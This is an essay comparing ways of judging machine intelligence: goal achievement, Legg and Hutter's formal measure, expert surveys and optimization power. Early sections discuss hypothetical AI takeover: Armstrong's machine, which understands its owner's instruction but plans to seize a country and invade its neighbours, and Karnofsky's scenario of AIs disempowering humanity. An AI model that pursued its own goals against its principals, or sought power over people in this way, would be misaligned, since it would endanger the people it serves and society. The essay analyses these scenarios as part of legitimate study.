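# Criteria for Machine Intelligence: Achieving Goals, Defeating Humans, and Other Tests

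## What it means to judge a machine's intelligence

People judge machine intelligence by several standards, and none is generally accepted. Some researchers call a machine intelligent to the extent that it achieves its goals. Others look for understanding, speed in learning unfamiliar tasks, the ability to tell whether a goal is worth having, or conversation that could pass for a person's. A machine can do well by one standard and badly by another, and disagreement between standards matters most when the machine does something harmful.

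In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a case of this kind. The owner of a paperclip factory casually tells the foreman to improve efficiency. The foreman plans to take over the country, devote its economy to making paperclips and the arms he needs, and invade the neighbouring countries for their iron. The owner would conclude that the foreman was an idiot, or was choosing to act like one, and would not be much afraid of him, since someone who misreads an instruction that badly is unlikely to conquer anything. Suppose the owner gives the same instruction to a superintelligent machine, and it produces the same plan. Armstrong held that the owner can no longer draw either conclusion. The machine may know exactly what the owner meant but pursue something else, because its programming gives it a different goal. Philosophers disagree about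 whether having such a goal would count against the machine's intelligence.

A harmful outcome alone is not enough to tell whether a machine was competent. Suppose a factory burns down while a machine is running it. The fire is evidence of competence if the machine lit it because its target counted insurance money as income, but of incompetence if the machine misread a thermometer and overheated a furnace. If faulty wiring in the building started the fire, it is evidence of neither.

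### Agents, environments and goals

An agent is a system that receives information and chooses actions, and its environment is whatever it receives information from and acts on. A driver, for example, is an agent whose environment includes the road and the other cars. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses a small gambling game as its example. Someone tosses two coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, and the coin tosses and payouts make up the environment. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins have a strong bias, a player who keeps count will notice after a while and change the guess. The player could be a person or a program, since the description doesn't specify what goes on inside the player.

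The agent also needs a goal. Legg and Hutter concede that an agent without one might be intelligent in some abstract way, but they argue that nobody could observe its intelligence and that it would make no practical difference. They supply the goal through a reward, much as a trainer does with a dog. In a narrow sense the dog only wants treats, but the trainer can get it to pursue almost anything by choosing what earns one.

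An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with a final goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of a tax return. Hardly anyone has a drive to fill one out, but people do it because the trouble from not filing would interfere with most other things they want. In Armstrong's factory, the iron mines and the invasion are both instrumental goals. An outsider who watched the troops cross the border would see only the instrumental goals and would have to infer the final one, since very different final goals could lead to the same invasion.

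### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists, following Noam Chomsky's work on language in the 1960s, distinguish what a system does on a given occasion (performance) from what it can reliably do under suitable conditions (competence), because the first is a poor guide to the second. A native speaker of English who says "swimmed" by mistake still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, adds the example of infants, who drop their favourite toys as though they didn't know that things fall. But when psychologists showed infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated unsupported, the infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. They had some grasp of gravity but lacked control of their hands.

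Sometimes the competence really is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but this could be because of their vocal tracts. So researchers raised one chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. As Firestone points out, Nim still failed after the most obvious obstacle was removed, which makes it much safer to conclude that he lacked the ability. Researchers can do the same with machines by removing whatever might be interfering with performance and testing again.

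A machine can also succeed at a test without having the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, mention the student who passes by cheating. A comparable program would do sums by looking them up in a giant memorised table, and would fail on any sum not stored there. But they object that researchers who study language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it) doubt a model's successes and almost always take its failures at face value. One of their counterexamples comes from work by Hu and Frank. When asked directly whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence, models often did worse than when the experimenters compared the probabilities the models gave to the two strings. The direct question tested the ability to judge grammar, which a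 model can lack while still following grammatical rules. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the distinction between performance and ability as a guard against both reading human traits into a machine too easily and dismissing an ability because the machine does not show it in a human way.

Firestone describes competence as what a system knows, but a critic could object that only people know things. Millière and Rathkopf avoid the objection by defining competence as the capacity to meet a standard of success on a task under ideal conditions. With this definition, an observer can call a machine competent without deciding whether it knows anything. The factory case is still difficult to judge because it involves two standards of success. The invasion plan is a ruinous failure by the owner's standard but may be excellent work by the standard built into the machine.

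### The goal-achievement criterion and its rivals

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered some seventy definitions and condensed what many of them shared into one sentence, which defines intelligence by how well an agent can achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". This is the goal-achievement criterion, which Legg and Hutter also turned into a formal measure.

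Under Legg and Hutter's definition, a machine must succeed in a "wide range" of environments to rate as highly intelligent. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was superb in only one. Legg and Hutter observe that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it. They regard learning and understanding as implicit in the definition because they think an agent needs both to succeed in many different settings. The definition does not consider whether the goals are good or whether anyone approves of them, so Armstrong's machine would not rate as less intelligent for pursuing the iron.

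Bostrom uses "intelligence" in a similar but narrower sense, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Other philosophers call this instrumental intelligence. This sense of intelligence underlies his orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

Four rival criteria recur in the dispute:

- Imitation: a machine is intelligent if people cannot tell its conversation from a person's, which is the idea behind Turing's test.
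- Understanding: right answers are not enough unless the machine grasps what they mean.
- Efficient learning: what counts is how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience, so that a young child, who can do far less than an adult, might still rank high.
- Reflection on goals: an intelligent agent can examine what it is aiming at and change its mind.

The last of these most directly challenges the goal-achievement criterion. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, point out that people sometimes reconsider their goals and act on the result. They expect anything with general intelligence, meaning ability across a wide range of tasks, to be able to do the same. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) goes further and suggests treating the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing as itself a form of intelligence.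 Machines built with that in mind could disagree with their designers about final goals.

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". A pocket calculator does so only in arithmetic, while a superintelligence would also far outperform lawyers, generals and chemists at their work. The definition leaves open whether such an intellect would be conscious. Müller and Cannon, however, are willing to call AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, superintelligent within its games.

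### Achieving goals, prevailing over resistance and doing harm

People arguing about dangerous machines often conflate three claims that can each be true without the others: that a machine achieves its goals, that it can do so while people resist, and that it harms people.

A navigation app that finds the quickest way to the airport achieves its goal, but nobody was trying to stop it, so its success is no evidence of what would happen if somebody did. A chess program faces an opponent who is trying to defeat it. But that opponent must follow the rules of chess, so a program that wins every game may still have no defence against someone who unplugs it.

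Whether a machine could defeat people who were free to use any means depends not only on its intelligence but also on what equipment it controls, whether anyone notices in time, and how many such machines there are. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky describes a hypothetical scenario in which machines with roughly human skills, and no better, set out to disempower humanity. He argues that if there were about as many of them as there are people, that alone would be "a civilization-level problem". If he is right, a machine victory would not prove that the machines were more intelligent than people, since they could have won through numbers. A defeat would also be weak evidence about their intelligence, since a very able machine might lose because it had nothing to fight with.

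Whether a machine has harmed anyone does not settle how intelligent it is. A badly controlled laser cutter can burn its operator without achieving any goal or meeting any resistance. Müller and Cannon reject the standard argument that superintelligence threatens human survival, but they accept that machines with merely instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people design or use them badly. An enormously capable machine whose only goal was to calculate more decimal places of pi, on the other hand, might never have hurt anyone, at least as long as it had all the computers it needed.

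Armstrong's story contains all three claims, but only as part of a plan. When the owner calls the foreman an idiot, nobody has taken over anything. The machine's plan could be perfectly directed at its goal and still fail against an army.

### What a criterion is for

The owner's verdict also depends on what the owner has to decide. If the owner is choosing who should run the factory, the foreman and the machine are equally unsuitable, and "idiot" is an adequate description of both. But to decide whether to warn the neighbouring countries, the owner needs to know whether the plan would work, and the word could be dangerously misleading.

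Definitions of intelligence similarly differ in purpose. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, separates dictionary definitions, which report how people use a word, from working definitions, which set a target for research. He compares working definitions using four requirements from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: a good definition stays close to common usage, draws a sharp boundary, leads to fruitful research and is as simple as possible. These requirements can conflict, and researchers weigh them differently. Wang finds that the existing definitions of artificial intelligence are not equivalent and are sometimes incompatible. He sees value in each but does not think they are all equally good.

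There is a strong case for using the goal-achievement criterion to predict danger. Bostrom defends his instrumental sense of "intelligence" as the most relevant one for working out what different kinds of system would do. A system could have great influence on the world without being fully rational or meeting any moral standard. An owner who watched only for signs of true understanding would miss a machine that could plan the invasion without it. But the criterion leaves out other dangers, such as the laser cutter.

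Predicting how useful a machine will be on new work is a different problem. Legg and Hutter had usefulness in mind, and in an earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, they defended their definition as capturing what they wanted from machines, a flexible capacity to succeed at many kinds of problem. But a high score on familiar tasks may reflect long practice, and an employer with an unfamiliar task would rather know how quickly the machine learns. Even that may not be enough. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Narayanan warns that evaluating a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for machines with abilities as broad as a person's, are divided in the same way. According to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), OpenAI defines AGI by outperforming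 humans at economically valuable work, while several other definitions emphasize generality.

Evidence that a machine achieves goals or defeats humans may do little to show whether it understands what it is doing. A record of achieved goals shows that something in the machine works, but people can agree on the whole record and still disagree about whether the machine understands.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, wants one definition rather than several criteria, so that the word means the same thing when people compare two machines as when they compare two people. Otherwise, Chen argues, two concepts will share one name and cause needless confusion. Chen's definition combines the ability to predict the future accurately with the ability to benefit from the predictions. Like Carnap, Chen holds that such a definition can be more or less satisfactory but not right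 or wrong. However, Carnap's study of probability is an awkward precedent for a single definition. As Chen recounts, Carnap concluded that people had been using "probability" for two separate things, the degree to which evidence confirms a claim and an event's long-run frequency, and that no broader concept could cover both.

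## How experts define intelligence

Chen wants a new definition partly because the existing ones, in Chen's view, take human beings as their model. Looking at how experts use the word "intelligence" makes it easier to judge whether it already has two meanings, as "probability" does. According to a reference article from EBSCO, most of the experts in a 1921 survey equated intelligence with one or more specific abilities. Lewis Terman chose abstract thinking, others preferred the ability to adapt or learn, and some included non-intellectual qualities such as perseverance. According to *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024), the psychologists Sternberg and Detterman repeated the exercise in 1986 and received two dozen definitions from two dozen experts.

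### From seventy definitions to one

Legg and Hutter collected 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. A few are hard to use, such as Woodrow's "the capacity to acquire capacity", or Boring's remark that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. But Legg and Hutter argued that many of the others, suitably interpreted, differ only in wording.

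They looked for recurring features and settled on three: intelligence is a property of an individual agent interacting with an environment, it is related to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. Each feature supplied a part of their one-sentence definition: the agent, the goals it achieves, and the "wide range of environments" in which it must achieve them.

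Legg and Hutter did not count how many definitions had each feature, but goals are much more common in the definitions by AI researchers than in the rest of the collection. The word "goal" appears in nine of the 18 definitions by AI researchers (including Legg and Hutter's own), two of the 35 by psychologists, and none of the 18 from dictionaries and groups. Some psychologists express the idea in other words. Das, for example, writes of planning "with an end in view". Solving a problem is also arguably a way of achieving a goal. Still, the sentence is closer to how AI researchers talk about intelligence than to how psychologists do.

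It also omits some qualities that would matter to the owner of Armstrong's paperclip factory. Stoddard's definition lists seven marks of intelligent activity, including "social value". A machine that planned to invade neighbouring countries for their iron would do badly by Stoddard's criteria. Binet, who helped to invent intelligence testing, put judgement or "good sense" at the centre. Legg and Hutter admit that it is difficult to argue that any definition is objectively correct, but they consider some clearly more concise, precise and general than others.

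### What specialists in human intelligence include

Snyderman and Rothman's *Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence and Aptitude Testing* (1987) gives some idea of how many experts would accept a given description of intelligence, which a collection of definitions doesn't show. In 1984, they mailed questionnaires to 1,020 social scientists and educators picked at random from the membership lists of scholarly organizations, and 661 completed them. One question listed 13 descriptions and asked respondents to tick every one they believed to be an important element of intelligence.

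Nearly all respondents selected abstract thinking or reasoning (99.3%), problem-solving ability (97.7%) and the capacity to acquire knowledge (96%), while 77.2% selected adaptation to one's environment. Goal-directedness, selected by 24%, ranked twelfth of the 13 options, ahead of achievement motivation (18.9%).

This looks like bad news for the goal-achievement criterion, but I would be a mistake to read the 24% as a vote against it.

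Almost all the experts included problem solving in intelligence, but most left out goal-directedness. That term suggests a character trait, the habit of keeping an aim in view, and a person can have that habit without being good at reaching the aim. But someone who solves a problem has reached a goal, even if another person set it.

Snyderman and Rothman also asked the experts how much various personal characteristics matter to performance on an intelligence test, on a scale from 1 (little importance) to 4 (very important). Achievement motivation averaged 2.87 and persistence 2.96. So the experts thought that motivation affects the score, but few thought it was part of what the score should measure.

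Rindermann, Coyle and Becker (2013), in *2013 survey of expert opinion on intelligence*, tried to replicate the study. They invited 1,237 people, of whom 228 took part and only 70 finished. Reasoning, abstract thinking and problem solving again ranked near the top, along with understanding, and achievement motivation was again in the lowest group. Goal-directedness was not on their list. The results were similar to the earlier ones, but they are weaker evidence because 18% of those invited took part, compared with 65% in the 1980s.

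### The bored child and the successful agent

According to Burt's definition in Legg and Hutter's collection, psychologists measuring intelligence try to rule out the effects of a child's "zeal, interest, industry, and the like". If a girl found a booklet of pattern puzzles dull but solved every one, a psychologist would take the result as good evidence of intelligence, regardless of her boredom.

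Her brother can't do the puzzles, but he badly wants a place in the school football team. He practises every morning, finds out which position the coach is short of, and gets in. Sternberg's definition of "successful intelligence" suits him better, since it is about skill in achieving whatever a person wants in life. An agent that gets what it wants resembles the brother. Its success may owe a good deal to planning, but persistence, strength or money could also have helped. (For a machine, "wants" need mean no more than having a target. Gignac and Szodorai point out that a chess program's goal of winning comes from its programmers.)

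The two ways of talking differ most when someone could do a task but doesn't. If the girl had handed in a blank booklet, her score would have been zero, but the psychologist would say that the test had failed to measure her ability. Gignac and Szodorai build this distinction into their definition of human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" through perception and thought. They separate this capacity from what people typically do, citing a correlation of only about 0.45 between overall intelligence and how much people typically engage in intellectual activity.

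They accept that Legg and Hutter's definition, like their own, centres on achieving goals. But they object that it does not specify maximal capacity, does not require the goals to be new to the agent, and leaves out the processes that produce the behaviour. The omission of capacity matters most for judging harm. Suppose a machine in charge of a warehouse lets the stock rot. If it was pursuing another goal, its failure may show indifference, like the blank booklet. Before calling it incompetent, an inspector would have to find out whether it could have kept the stock fresh.

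### What AI researchers include

Monett and Lewis (2018), in *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence*, gathered opinions from professionals in several sectors, hoping to produce a unified message about what artificial intelligence is and what it is for. In the public invitation, *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"*, Lewis asked readers to pass it on to "any homo sapiens" who might be interested and able to contribute. Such an open invitation is a reasonable way to collect ideas, but it makes the results hard to treat as the view of a particular profession.

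Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) later surveyed researchers for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*. They drew ten criteria from Legg and Hutter's collection and more recent literature, and gave a short explanation of each. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 303 people from fields including language processing, machine learning, cognitive science and neuroscience completed the survey. The table compares their choices with those of the specialists in human intelligence.

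| Element of intelligence | Snyderman and Rothman (1984 responses) | Højer and colleagues (2024–25 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 99.3% | 83% |
| Problem solving | 97.7% | 74% |
| Acquiring knowledge | 96% | 79% |
| Adaptation | 77.2% | 83% |
| Generalization (handling new kinds of data and situations) | not listed | 86% |
| Goals | 24% ("goal-directedness") | 55% ("goal achievement") |

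Goal achievement came eighth of the ten, ahead of interacting with an environment and having a body. The two surveys used different questions, so the gap between 24% and 55% can't be taken as a difference between the two professions. Højer and colleagues described goal achievement as accomplishing defined objectives and "optimizing for specific tasks", which is an ability rather than a character trait. That wording may also have put off people who associate intelligence with breadth. Someone who selected goal achievement, adaptability and generalization together would be close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but neither survey included a question about that definition as a whole.

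Højer and colleagues found no significant differences between research areas in the criteria people chose. Some groups were small, so real differences could have gone undetected, but the finding is a reason not to exaggerate the gap between the fields. The clearest contrast is in the wording of published definitions, where AI researchers write about goals and psychologists mostly write about mental abilities.

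The respondents agreed on criteria but not on which machines are intelligent. Only 29% called current systems based on language models intelligent. About 56% of students did, while about 77% of senior researchers disagreed. When respondents marked the intelligent items on a list of living things and machines, language models ranked between ants and amoebas. Systems that act as agents got slightly fewer votes than those that don't, which is odd if achieving goals is what people mean by intelligence. Only 32% listed goal achievement as something current systems lacked, compared with 59% for reasoning, so many respondents seem to have had other reasons for not calling them intelligent.

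Those judgements were about the systems of 2024 and are a poor guide to present ones. Four academics, two of them philosophers, have since argued in *Nature* that artificial systems are already generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that the conclusion is straightforward once people make fair comparisons and stop using humans as the measure. Their conclusion depends largely on which standards are reasonable.

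### Values in definitions of AGI

*Unsocial Intelligence* traces the lack of agreement to conflicting values. It starts from what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone healthy, for example, describes the state of their body and also expresses approval of it. If intelligence is a thick concept too, then anyone who defines it has to decide which kinds of behaviour are worth having, and a definition of AGI depends on that decision.

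Some proposed tests reflect choices about which abilities count as intelligence. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should be able to go into an average American home and make coffee. Other definitions leave out physical tasks, which treats them as less important. Suleyman and Bhaskar proposed asking a machine to turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months. This test measures only financial gain, so a machine that ran an excellent nursery school at a loss would fail.

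Even definitions that start out neutral can come to depend on values. In "Levels of AGI", Morris and colleagues set out to provide a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. But they rejected Suleyman and Bhaskar's money test partly because it might create risks of misalignment, in which a machine pursues aims its makers did not intend. *Unsocial Intelligence* treats this as evidence that concern about safety shaped the definition. It adds that the best vocabulary for assessing risk may not be the best for measuring progress.

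The paper applies the same criticism to the goal-achievement criterion. It uses the term "instrumentality thesis" for the view that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has, and warns that this view could lead to machines that optimize their designers' goals and cannot question them. This is a good objection to using the criterion to decide what to build, but a weaker one to using it to predict danger. Whether a given machine can make coffee, for example, doesn't depend on values, even if they determine whether that ability belongs in the definition of intelligence.

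*Unsocial Intelligence* objects to technical experts making value-laden choices on behalf of everyone else, not to the choices being value-laden. It recommends giving the people whom the technology will affect a say, for example through citizens' assemblies. On that view, even a well-conducted survey of experts would ask too narrow a group.

### What a survey can settle

Snyderman and Rothman were modest about their own results and wrote that "issues of fact are not settled via consensus". Rindermann and colleagues accepted that a single empirical study can overrule a majority, but they considered majority opinion among experts to be at least one indicator of truth. They cited Francis Galton's 1907 report on a competition to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was within 1% of the right answer.

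Guesses about an ox's weight can be checked with a scale, but no comparable test can show whether intelligence "really" includes adaptation. A survey can establish how experts use the word, though even that is hard to pin down. Only 53% of Snyderman and Rothman's respondents agreed that psychologists and educators had a consensus on which kinds of behaviour to call intelligent. Højer and colleagues received 303 complete responses and 86 incomplete ones. Many of the people who didn't finish stopped just after the questions about their background, when they would have had to say what they meant by intelligence. The sample consisted mostly of academics working in Europe and North America, and two people who both ticked "reasoning" may have meant different things by it.

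Matching common usage is also only one of Carnap's four requirements for a good definition. A definition that departs from common usage could still be the best choice for a particular purpose because it is more exact or leads to better research. Someone choosing a criterion for predicting danger would need to know whether machines that score highly on it are more dangerous, which can't be learned by counting ticked boxes.

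Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it makes no sense to rank systems by intelligence if their designers were working from very different definitions of it. A program meant to imitate the brain, for example, has a different aim from one meant to win at Go. Yet Wang observes that nearly all schools of AI research test their systems by setting tasks and seeing whether the system accomplishes them. Researchers who reject goal achievement as a definition of intelligence therefore still use it as evidence, although they disagree about which tasks to set and what the scores mean.

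## Scoring a machine by the goals it achieves

Legg and Hutter avoided choosing between tasks by including every task that a computer could set. Their formal measure, which they call universal intelligence, adds up an agent's success across all these tasks and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, and Legg and Hutter offer the measure as a definition, not a practical test. But a formula is easier to examine than a definition in words, and this one has some surprising consequences for machines that deal with people.

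### From moves to a total reward

In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. Mathematically, an agent is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. An environment is a similar rule for the next observation and reward.

In the game with two coins, the action is a guess of 0, 1 or 2 heads, the observation is the number of heads that come up, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. With fair coins, always guessing one head earns an average of 0.5 per round, while guessing at random earns about 0.33. If each coin instead lands heads 90% of the time, switching to two heads earns an average of 0.81 per round, while staying with one earns 0.18, which is worse than guessing at random.

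Legg and Hutter also had to decide how to compare rewards that arrive at different times. They describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, and another that spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, before it finds a way to earn 1. After 100 rounds the first agent leads with a total reward of about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds it has fallen behind. Researchers usually handle this by discounting later rewards, or counting them for less. But an agent that discounts by 5% per round has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead, and some problems require longer plans.

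They solved this by admitting only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. An agent's value in such an environment, written V, is its expected total reward. The coin game breaks the rule because its rewards can add up without limit, but it would qualify if a correct guess earned 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. With fair coins, V would then be 0.5 for the player who always guesses one head and 1/3 for the random player. This version favours quick learners, because an agent that needs ten rounds to work out that the coins are biased has less than a thousandth of the total reward left to win.

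### Giving simple environments more weight

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter based their weighting on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A more complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be marked wrong. Legg and Hutter wanted agents to benefit, on average, from preferring the simple explanation.

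They measure the complexity of an environment by K, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it by repeating one instruction. A long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Every extra bit of length halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2 to the power of minus K. The full formula is:

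$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and E is the set of qualifying environments. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the sum of its expected rewards across these environments, each multiplied by the environment's weight. Exact scores cannot be computed because no program can compute K for every environment.

Legg and Hutter checked the formula against some simple agents. One that acts at random scores low, since it misses even obvious patterns. A better agent keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation, takes that action 90% of the time and otherwise tries something at random. It scores higher than Deep Blue, which can't exploit even trivial patterns outside chess. The table helps little in a playground where resting at the bottom of a slide brings a small reward at once and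 climbing brings none until the ride down, so an agent that also looks two steps ahead scores higher still. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised and no real computer could run, scores highest. It considers every environment consistent with its experience, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

### The banknotes and the gun

Success in a single environment may be a matter of luck. In Legg and Hutter's example, a questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or No?" He hands over the note if the player says yes and keeps it if the player says no. An intelligent player might try both answers a few times, but would have settled on yes by the thirteenth note. The questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to that note. A very dim player who still hasn't noticed that yes brings money might say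 no and survive.

Legg and Hutter hold that "yes" was the intelligent answer, although it was fatal. An intelligent agent chooses what is likely to succeed, given what it knows, and sometimes that choice fails. The same reasoning applies to harm. Suppose a machine running a hospital pharmacy orders a drug from a supplier with a spotless record, and the batch turns out to be contaminated and injures patients. The injuries aren't evidence that the machine is incompetent, just as the dim player's survival wasn't evidence of competence. To judge the machine, an investigator would need to find out what it knew when it placed the order.

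The formula reduces the effect of luck by giving more weight to environments that shorter programs can describe. A game in which saying yes is always rewarded takes a shorter program than the same game with a gunman in round thirteen, because the second program has to specify the exception. The player who says yes therefore does well in the environment that has more weight.

Many environments are also necessary because no single environment can measure intelligence, at least when neither the agent nor the environment involves chance. Alexander (2019) proved this in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*. For any agent in a given environment, another agent can earn exactly the same reward by following a fixed list of moves and ignoring everything it observes, so a tape recording could play the banknote game perfectly.

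### Why beating people may count for little

A toy example shows how much the weights matter. Two agents, A and B, try three environments whose shortest descriptions are 2, 4 and 12 bits long.

| Length of description | Weight | A's reward | B's reward | Added to A's score | Added to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
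| 12 bits | 1/4,096 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| Total | | | | 0.156 | 0.125 |

B earns the maximum in the 12-bit environment, where A earns nothing, but still scores lower overall because A is slightly better at the two simple tasks. To match A's overall score, B would need perfect scores in 128 environments of that length, with A failing in all of them.

Suppose that the two short environments are guessing games and the long one is a struggle against human opponents. (A realistic description of people would need vastly more than 12 bits, so the environment's weight would be tiny.) Only B can defeat people, but A has the higher score. Anyone worried about losing to a machine has more reason to worry about B. Contests can establish that a machine beats people, but a victory by itself adds very little to the machine's score under this formula.

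Alexander objects more generally to the bias towards simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but Alexander says an agent's score depends almost completely on the few at or below that level.

Legg and Hutter could reply that this is what a measure of general intelligence should do. If B's talent for dealing with people reflected a broad ability to plan and learn, B would also score higher in many other environments. If it didn't, B would be a specialist like Deep Blue. This is a fair defence of the formula as a measure of breadth, but the score still isn't a good guide to danger, since a specialist in defeating people could do great harm. Legg and Hutter even suggest that people might not score very highly compared with some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialized for handling sensory information.

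But a short description doesn't always mean a weak opponent. A program that plays perfect chess can be quite short, since it only has to try every continuation to the end of the game and pick the best. It would take far too long to choose a move in practice, but K ignores running time. A program that imitates a particular club player, including her favourite openings and her tendency to tire after an hour, would have to be much longer. The formula therefore gives less weight to beating her than to drawing with the perfect player. Legg and Hutter mention other measures of complexity that take running time into account, which would reduce the extra weight given to the perfect player.

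Complexity can also be irrelevant to the task. Legg and Hutter imagine an extremely complicated environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. It has a long description, but an agent could succeed by doing nothing.

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that Legg and Hutter's definition excludes environments containing other intelligent agents, because nobody can infer how such agents will respond without some knowledge of their goals. If this means that the formula excludes opponents, it goes too far, because the formula sums over every program that meets the reward limit, including programs that learn, bluff and retaliate. But the formula fixes both the opponent's rules and the agent's reward in advance. It is therefore a poor fit for the sort of case that interests Weinbaum and Veitas, such as two rival traders who work out what they want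 only as they bargain.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a description depends on the language. A task that takes a page to explain in English might take one word in the jargon of a trade. For computer programs, the reference machine, a theoretical computer that can run any program, serves as the language. Suppose a different reference machine had a built-in command for the human opponents in the toy example, which shortened their description but left the other two unchanged. If that description shrank from 12 bits to 5, A and B would tie, and at 4 bits B would score higher.

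Because one reference machine can always run a program that imitates another, switching machines lengthens any description by at most the length of that program. But a change of only 10 bits multiplies or divides a weight by 1,024. Legg and Hutter admitted that the ranking of agents can change with the machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machines were simple, although *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* says that it could be significant for agents less complex than the reference machine.

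Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect could be enormous. They start with a version of AIXI built for one reference machine and note its first action. They then construct an environment in which that action leads to a reward of 0 for ever, and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 for ever. They choose a new reference machine that gives this environment almost all of the weight, say 99.9%. This version of AIXI had the highest possible score on the old machine, but on the new one it scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

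Leike and Hutter also show that a useless agent can score well. For any routine that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, they construct an environment where everything proceeds normally as long as the agent sticks to the routine, but the rewards stop forever as soon as it does anything else. With enough weight on that environment, an agent that follows the routine scores almost as high as any agent can. They call the measure "entirely subjective".

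These reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that people should regard them as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried to identify them by how easily machines can simulate one another, and found that the calculation he needed has no solution. Another idea is to accept only machines that can imitate a standard machine with a short program, and that the standard machine can imitate in the same way, but somebody has to choose the standard. The requirement might not exclude much either. One of the contrived machines keeps AIXI to a fixed routine for as long as the routine's expected reward exceeds a thousandth of the maximum, and it needs at most 10 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs.

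Alexander accepts the dependence and treats it as informative. He compares environments to voters, each choosing the agent that earned more reward there. Different sets of environments may measure different kinds of intelligence, and an agent that wins in one set may lose in another. Alexander points out that if environments can impose penalties as well as give rewards, there may be no obvious winner even between two agents. One might stop acting after earning a modest reward, while the other carries on and risks losing everything. Which is more intelligent depends on how much the judge dislikes risk.

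This seems the most useful reply for anyone trying to predict danger, who could choose a weighting that favours environments with people in them. They would have to defend that weighting, but they can't avoid choosing one. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, because for any agent there are environments that reward exactly what it does and punish everything else. Some comparisons are still useful, because the extreme cases in their results depend on giving one peculiar environment nearly all of the weight. An agent that came out ahead under many different weightings would not owe its success to any one of them.

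### Optimization power

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed ranking all possible outcomes by the agent's own preferences and calculating what share of them are at least as good as the one it achieved. The smaller the share, the greater the optimization power. Suppose a small factory has 1,024 possible timetables and a machine finds the one it ranks highest. A random choice would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing as well, and since 1,024 is 2^10, the machine has exerted 10 bits of optimization power. Finding the second-best timetable would score 9 bits. An outcome in the top millionth scores about 20 bits.

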